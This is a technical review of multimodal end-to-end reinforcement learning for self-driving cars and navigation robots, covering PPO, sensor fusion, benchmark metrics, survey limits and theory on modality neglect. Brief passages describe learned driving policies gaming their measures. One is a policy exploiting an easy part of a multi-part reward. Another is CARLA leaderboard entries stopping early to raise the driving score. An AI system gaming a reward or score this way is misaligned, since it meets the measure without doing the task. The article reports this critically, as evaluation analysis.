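# Multimodal end-to-end reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and robot control: reported successes and their limits

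## What it means to learn control directly from several sensors

A self-driving car or mobile robot has to turn sensor measurements into movement. Cameras supply images, and LiDAR, a scanning laser, supplies a cloud of points with a measured distance for each. Microphones, touch sensors and speedometers can provide other inputs. Each kind of input is a *modality*, so six cameras count as one modality, while a camera and a LiDAR count as two. The *policy* is the function that chooses an action from these inputs, and it is now usually a neural network. Multimodal end-to-end reinforcement learning (RL) trains one such network to map several modalities directly to steering, movement or a planned path. At least part of that training is by trial and error, using a numerical reward.

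Using a neural network to drive from several sensors is an old idea. *Multimodal End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues, 2019) describes ALVINN, a small network that three decades earlier had steered a van along a straight 400-metre path at about 2 km/h. Its input combined a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels with a grid of 8 by 32 laser distances. ALVINN learned from examples of correct steering, without rewards.

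### Modular and end-to-end systems

Suppose a car is waiting at a junction to turn across oncoming traffic. In a modular system, a perception stage draws a box around an approaching van and estimates its speed. A prediction stage estimates where the van will be in three seconds, a planning stage decides whether the gap is long enough and plans a path, and a control stage converts the path into steering and throttle. Engineers can inspect what each stage passes to the next. If the car pulls out in front of the van, they can check whether the perception stage missed the van or the prediction stage predicted its position wrongly.

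*End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the drawbacks of this convenient division into stages. Each stage has its own objective, such as average precision over all objects for a detector or safety and comfort for a planner, and errors accumulate along the chain. The interfaces also lose information. If the box format has no field for wheel angle, the planner never receives it, even if the van's front wheels are already turning.

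An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one trained network. During training, the error in the final path or action flows back through all the layers, so the driving task shapes the internal features. Such a network can still have parts that people can interpret. UniAD, a camera-based system from 2023, still detects, tracks and forecasts other vehicles, but it trains those functions to improve the final plan. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call the term "end-to-end" overloaded and consider this coupling to the final plan the important part. They also warn that joint training leaves room for shortcuts, in which the network can rely on the car's own speed or the route signal and neglect the camera. Listing a sensor as an input therefore doesn't show that the policy uses it.

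End-to-end driving policies usually receive a command such as "turn left at the next intersection" along with the sensor data, because the sensors cannot supply the destination. Xiao and colleagues point out that without a route instruction, a network at a crossroads could only choose a direction at random.

### The decision process

Reinforcement learning treats driving or navigation as a *partially observable Markov decision process*. Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, give a typical version for a driving system that they train in CARLA, an open-source simulator built on a game engine. It has five parts:

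- observations: at each time step the policy receives a camera image, the car's speed, navigation information and a text prompt
- actions: in the simplest version steering, throttle and brake
- transitions: the rules, here the simulator's physics and traffic, by which the world moves on after each action
- reward: a number for each step, in this case progress along the route scaled down by soft penalties, minus a hard penalty for events such as a collision or a red-light violation, which also end the episode
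- discount factor γ: a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less

The policy should maximise the expected *return*, the discounted sum of all rewards in an episode:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a crash ten seconds ahead counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its nominal penalty. γ therefore determines how far into the future outcomes meaningfully affect what the policy learns.

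"Partially observable" means that the observation does not fully determine the state of the world. A parked lorry can hide a cyclist, so two identical camera images can require different actions depending on whether a cyclist is there. Adding modalities reveals more of the state, since a microphone may pick up a siren from around the corner, but some of it remains hidden.

### Actor, critic and PPO

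A car learning by trial and error takes thousands of actions to reach its destination, some good and some bad, and the total return does not show which were which. *Actor-critic* methods address this credit assignment problem with two functions. The actor is the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action. The critic estimates the expected return from the current situation.

After each step the critic's estimate V can be compared with what happened. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, give the simplest form of the resulting *advantage*:

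A = r + γV(next situation) − V(present situation)

Suppose the critic estimates a return of 8 for the car's current situation. The car brakes, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a situation with an estimated return of 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the advantage is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 8 = 2. Braking turned out better than estimated, so training raises its probability in such situations. Training also moves the critic's estimate for the first situation from 8 towards 1 + 9 = 10.

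How far to raise the probability is a delicate matter. Simulated driving is expensive, so one would like to use each batch of experience for several updates, but repeated updates on the same batch can push the policy far from the one that gathered the data. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, limits the push. It computes the ratio ρ between the action's probability under the new policy and under the old one, and maximises the average of

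min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" cuts the ratio off at the ends of the interval and ε is a small number, often 0.2.

If the braking action has an advantage of 2 and its probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, the probability ratio is 1.5. The unclipped term is 1.5 × 2 = 3, and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. PPO uses the smaller term, 2.4, which stays the same if the probability rises further, so there is no incentive to push the ratio above 1.2. With an advantage of −2, the same ratio gives −3 and −2.4, and PPO uses the unclipped −3, which keeps the full penalty for making a bad action more likely.

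Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. Without the clip, the average was −0.39, worse than random, because the policy did very badly on one task. With the clip at ε = 0.2, the average was 0.82. The clip steadies learning by discouraging large changes in the probability of actions, but it doesn't limit how dangerous an action the policy may try on the road. Many recent driving systems drop the critic and compare several sampled outputs with one another, an approach known as group-relative optimisation.

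### Reward or demonstration

Imitation learning trains a network on recorded pairs of observations and expert actions, adjusting it until its outputs match the expert's as closely as possible. It needs no critic or reward. The method is simple, works on ordinary driving logs, and does not require crashes during training.

Imitation learning trains a policy to match an expert's driving, but its loss can miss differences in driving quality. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two paths equally far from the expert's, one smooth and the other full of needless braking. The imitation loss rates them the same, but a reward can separate them. A reward can also score situations that no expert entered, which matters because a policy's small errors compound and carry it away from the recorded states.

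According to Chen and colleagues, learning by trial and error requires an environment that tolerates unsafe actions and far more data than imitation. For that reason, nearly all the driving research they surveyed stayed in simulation. Someone must also write the reward, and the researchers warn that simple rewards based on progress and collision avoidance can encourage risky driving. The usual compromise is *post-training*, which first trains a competent policy by imitation, then refines it with rewards, preferences or a teacher.

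### How a network combines its sensors

Sensors produce data in different formats. An image is a grid of colours, a LiDAR scan is an unordered set of points, and speed is a single number. An *encoder*, a part of the network suited to that kind of input, turns each stream into a list of numbers called features. *Fusion* combines the streams and can happen at different points in the network.

Xiao and colleagues adapted one driving network to combine colour images and depth in the three main ways. *Early fusion* added depth as a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue, and a single encoder processed all four. *Middle fusion* used separate encoders for colour and depth, then joined their features. *Late fusion* ran two complete driving networks and merged their proposed actions. All the networks learned by imitating 25 hours of autopilot driving in the CARLA simulator. The simulator also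 supplied the depth data, which were coarsened to resemble LiDAR.

In the hardest test, an unfamiliar town in unfamiliar weather with traffic, the colour-only network completed 47% of its episodes and the depth-only network 69%. Early fusion reached 94%, and middle and late fusion 73% each. The benefit of a second modality looks reliable, but early fusion's lead is less certain because the team trained each design five times and kept the best run. The early-fusion runs scored 91, 77, 75, 71 and 71 on the validation routes, so the network used in the final test was an outlier. Early fusion's median lead over depth alone was 7 points.

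Early fusion also requires streams that line up pixel by pixel, which is possible for depth but not for sound. The robots in the SoundSpaces simulator, which navigate by sight and hearing, therefore need separate encoders. The best stage for fusion may also depend on the input. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reports that route commands work better when they enter the network late.

Since about 2021, many driving networks have combined camera and LiDAR features in their middle layers using *cross-attention*, an operation from the transformer architecture. Each camera feature produces a query, and each LiDAR feature produces a key and a value. The network compares each query with all the keys, turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds the weighted LiDAR values to the camera feature. An image patch showing a dark shape can thus be combined with the laser points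 from the same direction, and the network learns from data which points those are. Chen and colleagues credit attention with safer driving, but note that it takes a lot of computation and does not guarantee that the useful information gets through.

Fusion across time works similarly. A *recurrent* network keeps a running summary and updates it with each new set of features, while a transformer can store earlier features and attend to them. Either kind of memory helps with partial observability. For example, a cyclist who was visible two seconds ago but is now hidden behind the lorry can still influence the decision to wait.

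"Multimodal" also has a statistical meaning in this literature, which causes confusion. It can describe a planner that outputs several candidate paths, in the sense of a distribution with several peaks. Guan and colleagues give the example of an unprotected turn, where a car may reasonably wait, creep forward or go. VADv2 is multimodal in this sense, but it takes only camera images. Yang and colleagues use the word more loosely still, for a camera image combined with a navigation command and the car's own state.

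### Three things called end-to-end reinforcement learning

The phrase "end-to-end reinforcement learning" is also imprecise. In its strictest sense, it means that the reward trains every weight in the network, from the first layer behind the camera to the steering output. Chen and colleagues cite a real car that learned this way to follow a lane on an empty street, and note that imitation learning had achieved a similar task three decades earlier. As of the 2024 revision of their survey, they knew of no driving policy trained end to end by reward that could compete with imitation learning. They say this is probably because the reward signal is too weak to train the deep networks that perception requires.

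CLEAR, by Shi and colleagues, avoids that difficulty by training very little. It starts with a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained image-and-text model that has been adapted by imitation to output a path, and freezes its image encoder and language model. PPO then trains a small network that outputs five numbers, which correct the path at four points and adjust the target speed. After 100 million simulated steps, the driving score on a set of long CARLA routes rose from 18 to 40, and the share of routes completed successfully rose from zero to a quarter. The reward produced this large gain without changing perception, so if the frozen encoder discards a faint cue, this training cannot recover it. Many systems fall between these cases, for instance by using the reward to adjust a whole network that imitation has already trained.

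In other work, the policy that handles the sensors receives no reward. Chen and colleagues describe Roach, which first trains a teacher by reinforcement learning on *privileged information*, a bird's-eye map of the simulator's exact state that no real car has. The teacher then drives to generate a dataset, from which a policy with ordinary sensors learns by imitation. Only the teacher learns by trial and error, so the sensor policy learns to copy good decisions without experiencing what follows from its own blind spots.

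### What the scores measure

The simplest measure is the *success rate*, the share of test episodes that count as successful under the benchmark's definition. In the CARLA benchmark that Xiao and colleagues used, an episode succeeds if the car completes the route in time, even if it collides with something on the way. Their 94% success rate could therefore include many crashes.

For indoor robots, success means stopping near the goal. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommends a default threshold of twice the robot's width, which came to 40 centimetres in two of its standard test sets. It also requires the robot to declare that it has finished, so passing the goal does not count. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 metres as the typical threshold for robots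 that follow spoken or written directions, so a robot that stops 2 metres short would succeed under this threshold but fail under the 40-centimetre one.

Anderson and colleagues also proposed *success weighted by path length* (SPL), which penalises detours:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. For example, if a robot runs four episodes, each with a shortest path of 10 metres, and succeeds in three of them after travelling 10, 12.5 and 20 metres, the terms are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. SPL is then 0.575, while the success rate is 75%. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that the shortest path is often not the fastest, and that a robot can pause or turn on the spot without lowering its SPL. The formula also doesn't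 account for contact with obstacles.

CARLA's public leaderboard uses a *driving score*, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.60, each collision with a pedestrian by 0.50 and each red light run by 0.70. A car that covers 80% of a route and hits one vehicle gets 80 × 0.60 = 48, the same score as a car that drives 48% of the route without infractions and then stops.

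Entrants found that they could score higher by stopping early. Under the old formula, a policy that hits one vehicle in every quarter of the route scores 100 × 0.6⁴ = 13 if it drives to the end, but 50 × 0.6² = 18 if it stops halfway. CARLA changed the formula for this reason in March 2025 and advised against comparing scores across the two versions. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* sets the penalty factor at 1 / (1 + the sum of the infraction coefficients), with a coefficient of 0.70 for a vehicle collision. The same policy now scores 26 for the whole route and 21 for half. Its full-route score has doubled, but the car that covered 80% with one collision scores 47 instead of 48, so readers can hardly tell from a result like that which version a paper used.

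### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An *open-loop* test shows the policy a recording and compares its planned path with what the human driver did next. The recordings often come from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 real drives of about 20 seconds each. Such tests need few resources, are repeatable, and use real sensor data. But the policy's output doesn't affect the recording, so if the policy drifts towards the kerb, the next frame still shows the human's position in the middle of the lane. The comparison also lowers the score for legitimate choices. Chen and colleagues give the example of a merge where the car could reasonably go now or later, but the recording shows only one of these. Guan and colleagues add that a model can do well on such tests largely by using the car's own motion, with little help from its sensors, which makes open-loop scores poor evidence for the value of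 any modality.

In a *closed-loop* test, the policy's actions determine what it senses next, so it must recover from its own errors. Bench2Drive, a benchmark of short CARLA routes with traffic that reacts, is closed-loop. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark built on real recordings, falls between open-loop and closed-loop. The policy plans once, and the benchmark simulates the plan for a few seconds and scores it for collisions, progress and comfort, but the other road users move as recorded. Yang and colleagues class NAVSIM's first version as essentially open-loop.

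The results compiled by Guan and colleagues show that the two kinds of test can rank systems differently. EvaDrive has the highest score in their table on that version of NAVSIM, 94.9, and a driving score of 65 on Bench2Drive. AutoVLA scores lower on NAVSIM, at 89.1, but higher on Bench2Drive, at 79. Closed-loop results are stronger evidence about driving, though Bench2Drive's depend on CARLA's artificial images and traffic. Guan and colleagues therefore want any strong claim to be supported by both kinds of score, at least one from real recordings and one from a simulator that reacts to the vehicle.

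## What the published surveys count and conclude

Surveys of reinforcement learning from several sensors are a good guide to what researchers have tried, but much weaker evidence of how well it works. Yang and colleagues compile published results for 29 driving policies that went through post-training, and only three have scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive.

### How the surveys chose their papers

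Guan and colleagues explain their selection most clearly. They searched publishers' databases, preprint servers and benchmark sites for work from 2015 to June 2026, and followed citations in both directions from well-known systems. They screened 432 records and kept 114. They excluded proprietary systems with too little disclosed detail to compare, and acknowledge that this biases the survey towards public research and away from companies' fleet monitoring and safety validation.

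Delavari and colleagues reviewed about 100 papers on reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator. They say the papers come from IEEE and ACM and concern single vehicles, but they do not describe how they searched. Much reinforcement learning research appears at NeurIPS and ICLR, whose proceedings neither organization publishes, so the review's percentages describe this collection better than the whole field.

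In *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, Kapse (2026) names the databases and search terms but follows no formal protocol for systematic reviews. Kapse prioritises highly cited papers and established venues, which favours successful systems. In *Multimodal Perception for Goal-oriented Navigation*, Leong and Tang (2025) review about 200 articles on indoor robots that have to reach a coordinate, a type of object, a place shown in a photograph or the source of a sound.

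### What the CARLA papers have in common

More than 80% of the papers that Delavari and colleagues reviewed use *model-free* methods such as PPO, which learn from experience without learning to predict how the world will respond. A *model-based* method also learns to predict the next situation and reward, so the policy can train on predicted drives. This can greatly reduce the amount of simulation needed, but the policy can learn bad behaviour from prediction errors. The survey's table of key papers has only four model-based entries and three that combine the two approaches.

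Delavari and colleagues call PPO the dominant model-free algorithm in driving research, yet their table lists 16 papers under PPO and 20 under deep Q-networks. A deep Q-network estimates the return of every action on a fixed list and picks the one with the highest estimate, so it can steer only in discrete steps. The lists range from fewer than ten actions to 190.

The inputs matter more for multimodal control. Most of the papers use either a front camera or numbers taken directly from the simulator. Delavari and colleagues group together 18 papers whose policies receive quantities such as the car's position, its speed and the distance to nearby vehicles. These policies learn from rewards but never have to find another car in an image. Many studies also rely on CARLA's *waypoints*, which mark the correct route along the road. The policy then has little need to work out from its sensors where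 the road goes, and may struggle when the waypoints are absent.

Delavari and colleagues criticise the field for using so little LiDAR, radar and other complementary sensing, and say that combined inputs "consistently improve situational awareness and decision-making performance". They support this with a list of systems, but don't pool results from tests with and without the extra input. Some of the listed systems combine a camera with LiDAR, while others combine several cameras, or an image with the car's speed. The list shows that researchers have built policies with combined inputs, but not how much a second modality contributes.

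The test conditions were often easy. Most studies used only a few of CARLA's towns, particularly Town01 and Town02, which have relatively simple layouts. Fewer tested on the roundabouts of Town03 or the multilane highways of Town04 to Town06.

Delavari and colleagues found 95 different evaluation metrics. In their table of common ones, 54 papers report the average reward, 44 a success rate and 11 a driving score. The average reward is the most common metric but the least comparable, because each team defines its own reward. Doubling every reward and penalty would double the average without changing how the car drives.

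Physical tests were rare, though Delavari and colleagues give no count. One team compared three variants of deep Q-learning on a converted ride-on toy car. Another built a golf-cart prototype but had not yet collected any real sensor data.

### Why two success rates may not be comparable

Some studies in the CARLA survey tested driving in Town01 without obstacles. Another used Town02 with 30 vehicles and 50 pedestrians. If policy A succeeded in 95 of 100 episodes under the first conditions and policy B in 80 of 100 under the second, these hypothetical rates would not show which policy drives better.

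| | Town01, no obstacles | Town02, 30 vehicles and 50 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 95% | not tested |
| Policy B | not tested | 80% |

Ranking the two policies requires success rates measured under the same conditions. Suppose B left its lane in four of its 20 failed episodes and hit another road user in the other 16. Without traffic it might have completed those 16 and scored 96%, slightly more than A. Policy A has never had to brake for a pedestrian, so its success rate in traffic could be anywhere from 95% down to almost zero. Delavari and colleagues cite a controller whose high success rate on empty roads fell quickly once moving obstacles or poor visibility were introduced. Running 10,000 episodes instead of 100 would make both published rates more precise, but it still wouldn't show how A performs in traffic or how B performs without it.

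The studies also use different towns and may define success differently. Some end an episode as soon as the car crosses a lane marking, while others let it stray two or three metres from its path. Time limits range from 8 seconds for crossing an intersection to 300 seconds for a route.

Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems. For example, one team tested four algorithms on the same traffic-merging task, and trust region policy optimisation, a predecessor of PPO, had the highest success rate at 92.9%. That ranking is fair for merging under those conditions, but it is weak evidence of how the algorithms would rank on roundabouts.

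### From learning by reward alone to post-training

In 2024, Chen and colleagues judged that reinforcement learning alone still trailed imitation learning. By July 2026, when Yang and colleagues published their survey, many researchers had stopped treating the two as alternatives and moved to post-training. Yang and colleagues sort post-training methods into four families by the source of the correction.

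*Distillation* trains a student policy to imitate a teacher. It works best when the student drives and the teacher provides the action it would have taken in each situation the student reaches. The student then learns to recover from its own mistakes, which rarely appear in expert recordings. Many systems combine this with a reward and use the teacher mainly to keep the policy from losing its driving ability.

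*Preference-based alignment* uses pairs of paths, one preferred to the other. The judgement can come from a person, a safety rule or a vision-language model. The standard method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ] )

where π is the probability that the current policy gives a path, π₀ is the probability under the starting policy, β sets the strength of the update, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start π equals π₀, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred path and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4. With β = 1, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The policy learns only from the pairs it sees, so two nearly identical paths teach it little about the trade-off between comfort and safety.

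*Reinforcement learning* trains the policy with rewards, mostly in the group-relative form, where a path's advantage depends on how its score compares with its group's average. Suppose a planner samples four paths at a quiet junction and each scores 0.9. All four equal the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the scene. Yang and colleagues therefore stress varied samples and difficult scenes. They also warn that when a reward has several parts, the policy can raise the total by exploiting an easy part without driving better overall.

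*Test-time refinement* leaves the policy unchanged. The policy proposes several paths, and a separate scorer selects one. The scorer can select a good path that the policy would not have chosen, but if all the proposed paths are poor, it can only select the best of them.

Only one of the four families is reinforcement learning in the usual sense, and many systems combine two or more of them. A gain after "post-training" may therefore not come from trial and error.

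Yang and colleagues have three main complaints about how researchers measure such gains:

- **Saturated benchmarks.** In their table, 19 of the 21 scores on NAVSIM's first version lie between 88.7 and 91.7. EponaV2 and SpanVLA are 0.1 points apart there, but 12 points apart on a harder set of scenes.
- **Road tests that do not match.** Several teams have now tested on real vehicles or real footage, but with different vehicles, sensors, scenarios and metrics.
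- **Missing computing costs.** Many papers do not say how long the policy takes to produce a path, although a team can measure this without a car. The published figures need care too. Alpamayo-R1's 99 milliseconds is an end-to-end latency, while DriveAnchor's 2.06 milliseconds is an inference time, so the ratio between them is not a clean measure of which system is faster.

The missing costs are the least excusable of these gaps. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 metres in 99 milliseconds.

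### Where the reviewers agree and disagree

The driving surveys broadly agree that driving systems still rely mostly on imitation learning. Guan and colleagues think reinforcement learning is most useful for recovery, interaction with traffic and objectives that demonstrations do not capture. Of the 20 entries in their table of representative work, only one, a collection of policies tested on Bench2Drive, includes reinforcement learning among its training signals. Only the entry for TransFuser, which learned by imitation, lists LiDAR. Most of the best-known end-to-end driving systems are therefore not examples of multimodal reinforcement learning, and their successes are at best indirect evidence for it.

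Reviewers of research on both cars and indoor robots worry about moving from simulation to the real world. Leong and Tang note that simulated buildings now look quite realistic, but their physics, sensor noise and acoustics still differ from reality. Most benchmarks also limit the robot to a few fixed moves, such as a step forward or a turn, whereas a physical robot needs continuous control. In *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Decision-Making and Control*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) likewise single out learning efficiency and generalisation to different conditions as the properties that need to improve.

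The surveys agree less about sensors. Delavari and colleagues mostly see a shortage of them. Leong and Tang study robots that already have both sight and hearing, and find that one sense usually dominates. When these robots navigate towards a sound, they often use hearing to find the direction and vision to avoid obstacles. That division may be sensible, but it means an extra sensor can add much less than a diagram of the system suggests. Guan and colleagues recommend removing modalities in closed-loop tests to see how much each one contributes.

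The surveys disagree most sharply about modular systems. Kapse treats end-to-end and modular driving as opposing designs and favours hybrids of the two. Kapse proposes twelve yes-or-no criteria for choosing a design and applies them to ten systems built between 1989 and 2023. Kapse counts seven of the resulting recommendations as correct in the abstract, but as "correct or partial" in the main text. Even ten out of ten would show only that the criteria reproduce what engineers chose, which may not have been the best or safest design.

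Guan and colleagues reject the opposition between end-to-end and modular systems, since a jointly trained system can still have parts that people can inspect. They ask which of these parts should stay fixed for safety and debugging, which seems the more useful question. Many of Kapse's hybrids would probably count as end-to-end under Guan and colleagues' definition, so part of the dispute is over what the term means.

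### What a survey cannot show

Surveys draw on published work, and successes are easier to publish. Suppose 20 teams add a microphone to a robot that gains nothing from it. By luck, three see a clear improvement and publish, while the other 17 don't publish. Anyone who surveys the published papers will find three successes and no failures. The same selection can happen within a paper, as with Xiao and colleagues' best-of-five runs.

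Medical researchers often combine trials into a *pooled effect size*, the average benefit across studies, with more weight for the more precise ones:

pooled effect = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here dᵢ is the difference that study i found between otherwise identical systems with and without the treatment, and wᵢ is 1 divided by the square of dᵢ's standard error. Suppose one study finds that LiDAR raises the success rate by 12 points, with a standard error of 4, and another finds a gain of 4 points, with a standard error of 2. The weights are 1/16 and 1/4, and the pooled gain is 5.6 points, closer to the more precise study's result.

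Estimating the effect of a sensor or of reinforcement learning across studies requires matched comparisons and a measure of uncertainty from each study. Delavari and colleagues give no such estimate for sensor fusion. Yang and colleagues tabulate scores as each team reported them, but the policies differ in network, training data and reward, so averaging the scores would not isolate either effect. Guan and colleagues describe their comparisons as a map of claims rather than a ranking, and ask future papers to report the sensor set-up, the number of runs, the random seeds and confidence intervals.

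## What theory predicts about learning from several sensors

Published scores rarely isolate what an extra sensor or a reward contributes, so theoretical predictions are useful. Much of the relevant theory concerns *supervised learning*, in which a network learns from examples with known correct answers, as in imitation learning. Only part of it applies to reinforcement learning.

### An ideal policy never loses from an extra sensor

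Suppose a car is waiting at a blind junction, and in 10% of cases another vehicle is approaching outside its camera's view. Going earns a reward of 1 if the road is clear and −20 if it is not, while waiting earns 0. With the camera alone, going earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 on average, so the best policy always waits and earns 0. With a microphone that always detects the approaching vehicle, the car can go whenever the microphone detects nothing, and it earns 0.9 on average. If the microphone delivers only noise, the best policy ignores it and still earns 0.

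Adding a sensor can't make the best possible policy worse, because a policy can ignore the new sensor. For example, every policy for a camera alone is also a policy for a camera and microphone that gives the microphone no weight. This holds for any reward in a partially observable decision process, so it applies to RL. The proof assumes that the added sensor doesn't slow the policy down and that training finds the best policy.

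Training on limited data often doesn't. Huang, Du and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Multi-modal Learning Better than Single (Provably)*, analysed that case for supervised learning. They assume that the network can represent the true relationship, that a network with more modalities can do everything that one with fewer can, and that training reaches the lowest possible training loss. Their bound then favours the extra modalities if

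reduction in training loss ≥ √(C₂/m) − √(C₁/m)

where m is the number of training examples, and C₁ and C₂ measure how complex the functions are that the network can represent with fewer and with more modalities. Let C₁ be 100 for a camera and C₂ be 400 for a camera and microphone, and let the microphone lower the training loss by 0.05. With 10,000 examples the right-hand side is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the bound doesn't favour the microphone. With a million examples it is 0.01, and the microphone is worth having.

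Huang and colleagues also trained networks to recognise emotions. Accuracy was 49.9% with text alone and 53.9% with text, video and audio together. When trained on a thousandth of the 13,200 examples, the network using all three modalities reached 32.2%, less than those using text with video or text with audio. Results from so little data varied a good deal between runs, however.

### Joint training can neglect a sensor

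Even with plenty of data, a network may fail to find the good solution that theory says exists. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained networks to recognise human actions in 240,000 short videos. A network that used only colour images was right 72.6% of the time. Adding sound lowered this to 71.4%, and adding both sound and optical flow, the apparent motion between frames, lowered it to 70.0%. The larger networks could have matched the first one by ignoring the extra inputs, but they didn't learn to do so.

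Wang and colleagues blame *overfitting*, the learning of patterns that hold only in the training examples, which happens at a different speed in each modality. They divide the growth in overfitting by the improvement on new examples. Suppose that during a period of training, the image network's loss on new examples falls by 0.20, while the gap between its losses on new and training examples widens by 0.05, giving a ratio of 0.25. If the sound network's loss on new examples falls by 0.04 and its gap widens by 0.12, its ratio is 3. A single training schedule will run too long for the sound network or stop too early for the image network.

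The proposed remedy, Gradient-Blending, gives each modality its own loss, weighted by its improvement divided by the square of its overfitting. In this example, the image loss gets a weight of 0.20/0.05² = 80 and the sound loss 0.04/0.12² ≈ 2.8. With this method, images and sound together reached 75.8%, so the sound did contain useful information.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* that joint training can neglect a modality in a simplified classifier. The classifier encodes each of two modalities with one layer and adds the resulting features, a form of late fusion. Either modality alone is enough to identify the class in all but a small share of examples. Training starts from small random weights. For each class, one encoder starts out slightly better aligned with the useful feature, learns it faster and widens its lead. Once that encoder classifies the training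 examples correctly, little error remains to train the other. A modality with a stronger signal is more likely to be learned, but even a much weaker modality is sometimes the one learned.

The resulting error on new examples is approximately

p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂

where pᵣ is the probability that modality r wins, and μᵣ is the share of examples in which it is insufficient. Suppose the camera is insufficient in 2% of examples and the microphone in 10%, and the camera wins 70% of the time. The joint network's error is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%, more than double the 2% of a camera-only network. If the two sensors fail independently, an ideal combination would be wrong in only about 0.2% of cases. The joint network's training error is zero all the same, so the training curve gives no hint of the problem.

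*Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) shows that the modality a network learns first need not be the more useful one. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) finds that training each modality separately beforehand can end the competition between modalities, but the wrong schedule can prolong, worsen or reverse it. All these analyses concern supervised learning. PPO also trains its encoders by gradient descent on a shared objective, so similar neglect of a modality is plausible, but these theorems don't establish it.

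### A siren in one episode out of a hundred

The reward can also lead a policy to neglect a sensor if ignoring it barely lowers the average score. Suppose a good drive earns 100 points. In 1% of episodes, an ambulance approaches out of sight with its siren on, and a car that fails to give way loses 40 points. A policy that ignores its microphone averages 99.6 points, compared with 100 for one that always responds correctly.

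That 0.4-point difference is hard to detect in training. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of 20/√1000 ≈ 0.63 points, which is larger than the difference. PPO's critic gives it more detailed information than such averages, but it can learn about sirens from only about ten of the 1,000 episodes.

Learning to use the microphone can even lower the reward at first. Suppose a half-trained policy brakes for harmless noises in 5% of the ordinary episodes, which make up 99% of all episodes, and loses 10 points each time. The average loss is 0.99 × 0.05 × 10 ≈ 0.5 points per episode, more than the policy could gain by handling every siren correctly. Training then favours ignoring the microphone, although a policy that could tell sirens from harmless noises would score higher.

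The success rate would fall by at most one percentage point, even if the car failed every time there was a siren. Developers can put sirens in a quarter of the training episodes, which raises the average loss from ignoring them from 0.4 to 10 points, but they have to know beforehand that sirens matter. A more general approach is to hide, during part of training, the sensor that the policy relies on most, as *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) does for robots that learn by imitation.

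### Imitation errors compound

Suppose an imitation-trained policy chooses the wrong action in one of every 10,000 situations that the expert meets, an error rate of ε = 0.0001. It drives for a minute at ten decisions a second, so the horizon T is 600 steps. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the policy would average Tε = 0.06 mistakes per drive. But a mistake can take the car to the edge of the lane, where the expert never drove, and in the worst case every later action is wrong too. A first mistake happens in about 6% of drives, with 300 steps left on average, so the worst-case average is about 18 wrong steps per drive.

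Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the general bound:

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

Here π is the learned policy, π\* is the expert, and J is the expected total cost of a drive, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. In the example, the extra cost is at most 36. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the bound.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced the standard remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"):

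1. The expert drives, and a first policy learns to imitate the recording.
2. The policy drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the correct action.
3. A new policy learns from all the data collected so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

If a policy has an error rate of ε in the situations its own actions lead to, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most extra cost one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 5, the bound in the example falls from 36 to 0.3. If the mistake is a crash that even the expert can't recover from, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

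Closed-loop RL shares DAgger's main benefit. The policy drives during training, so it also visits the edge of the lane, where the rewards indicate which actions lead back. RL needs no expert, but the policy has to discover those actions by trial and error, and DAgger's guarantee doesn't cover whether it will. Rewards computed on recorded scenes, as in NAVSIM, don't provide this benefit.

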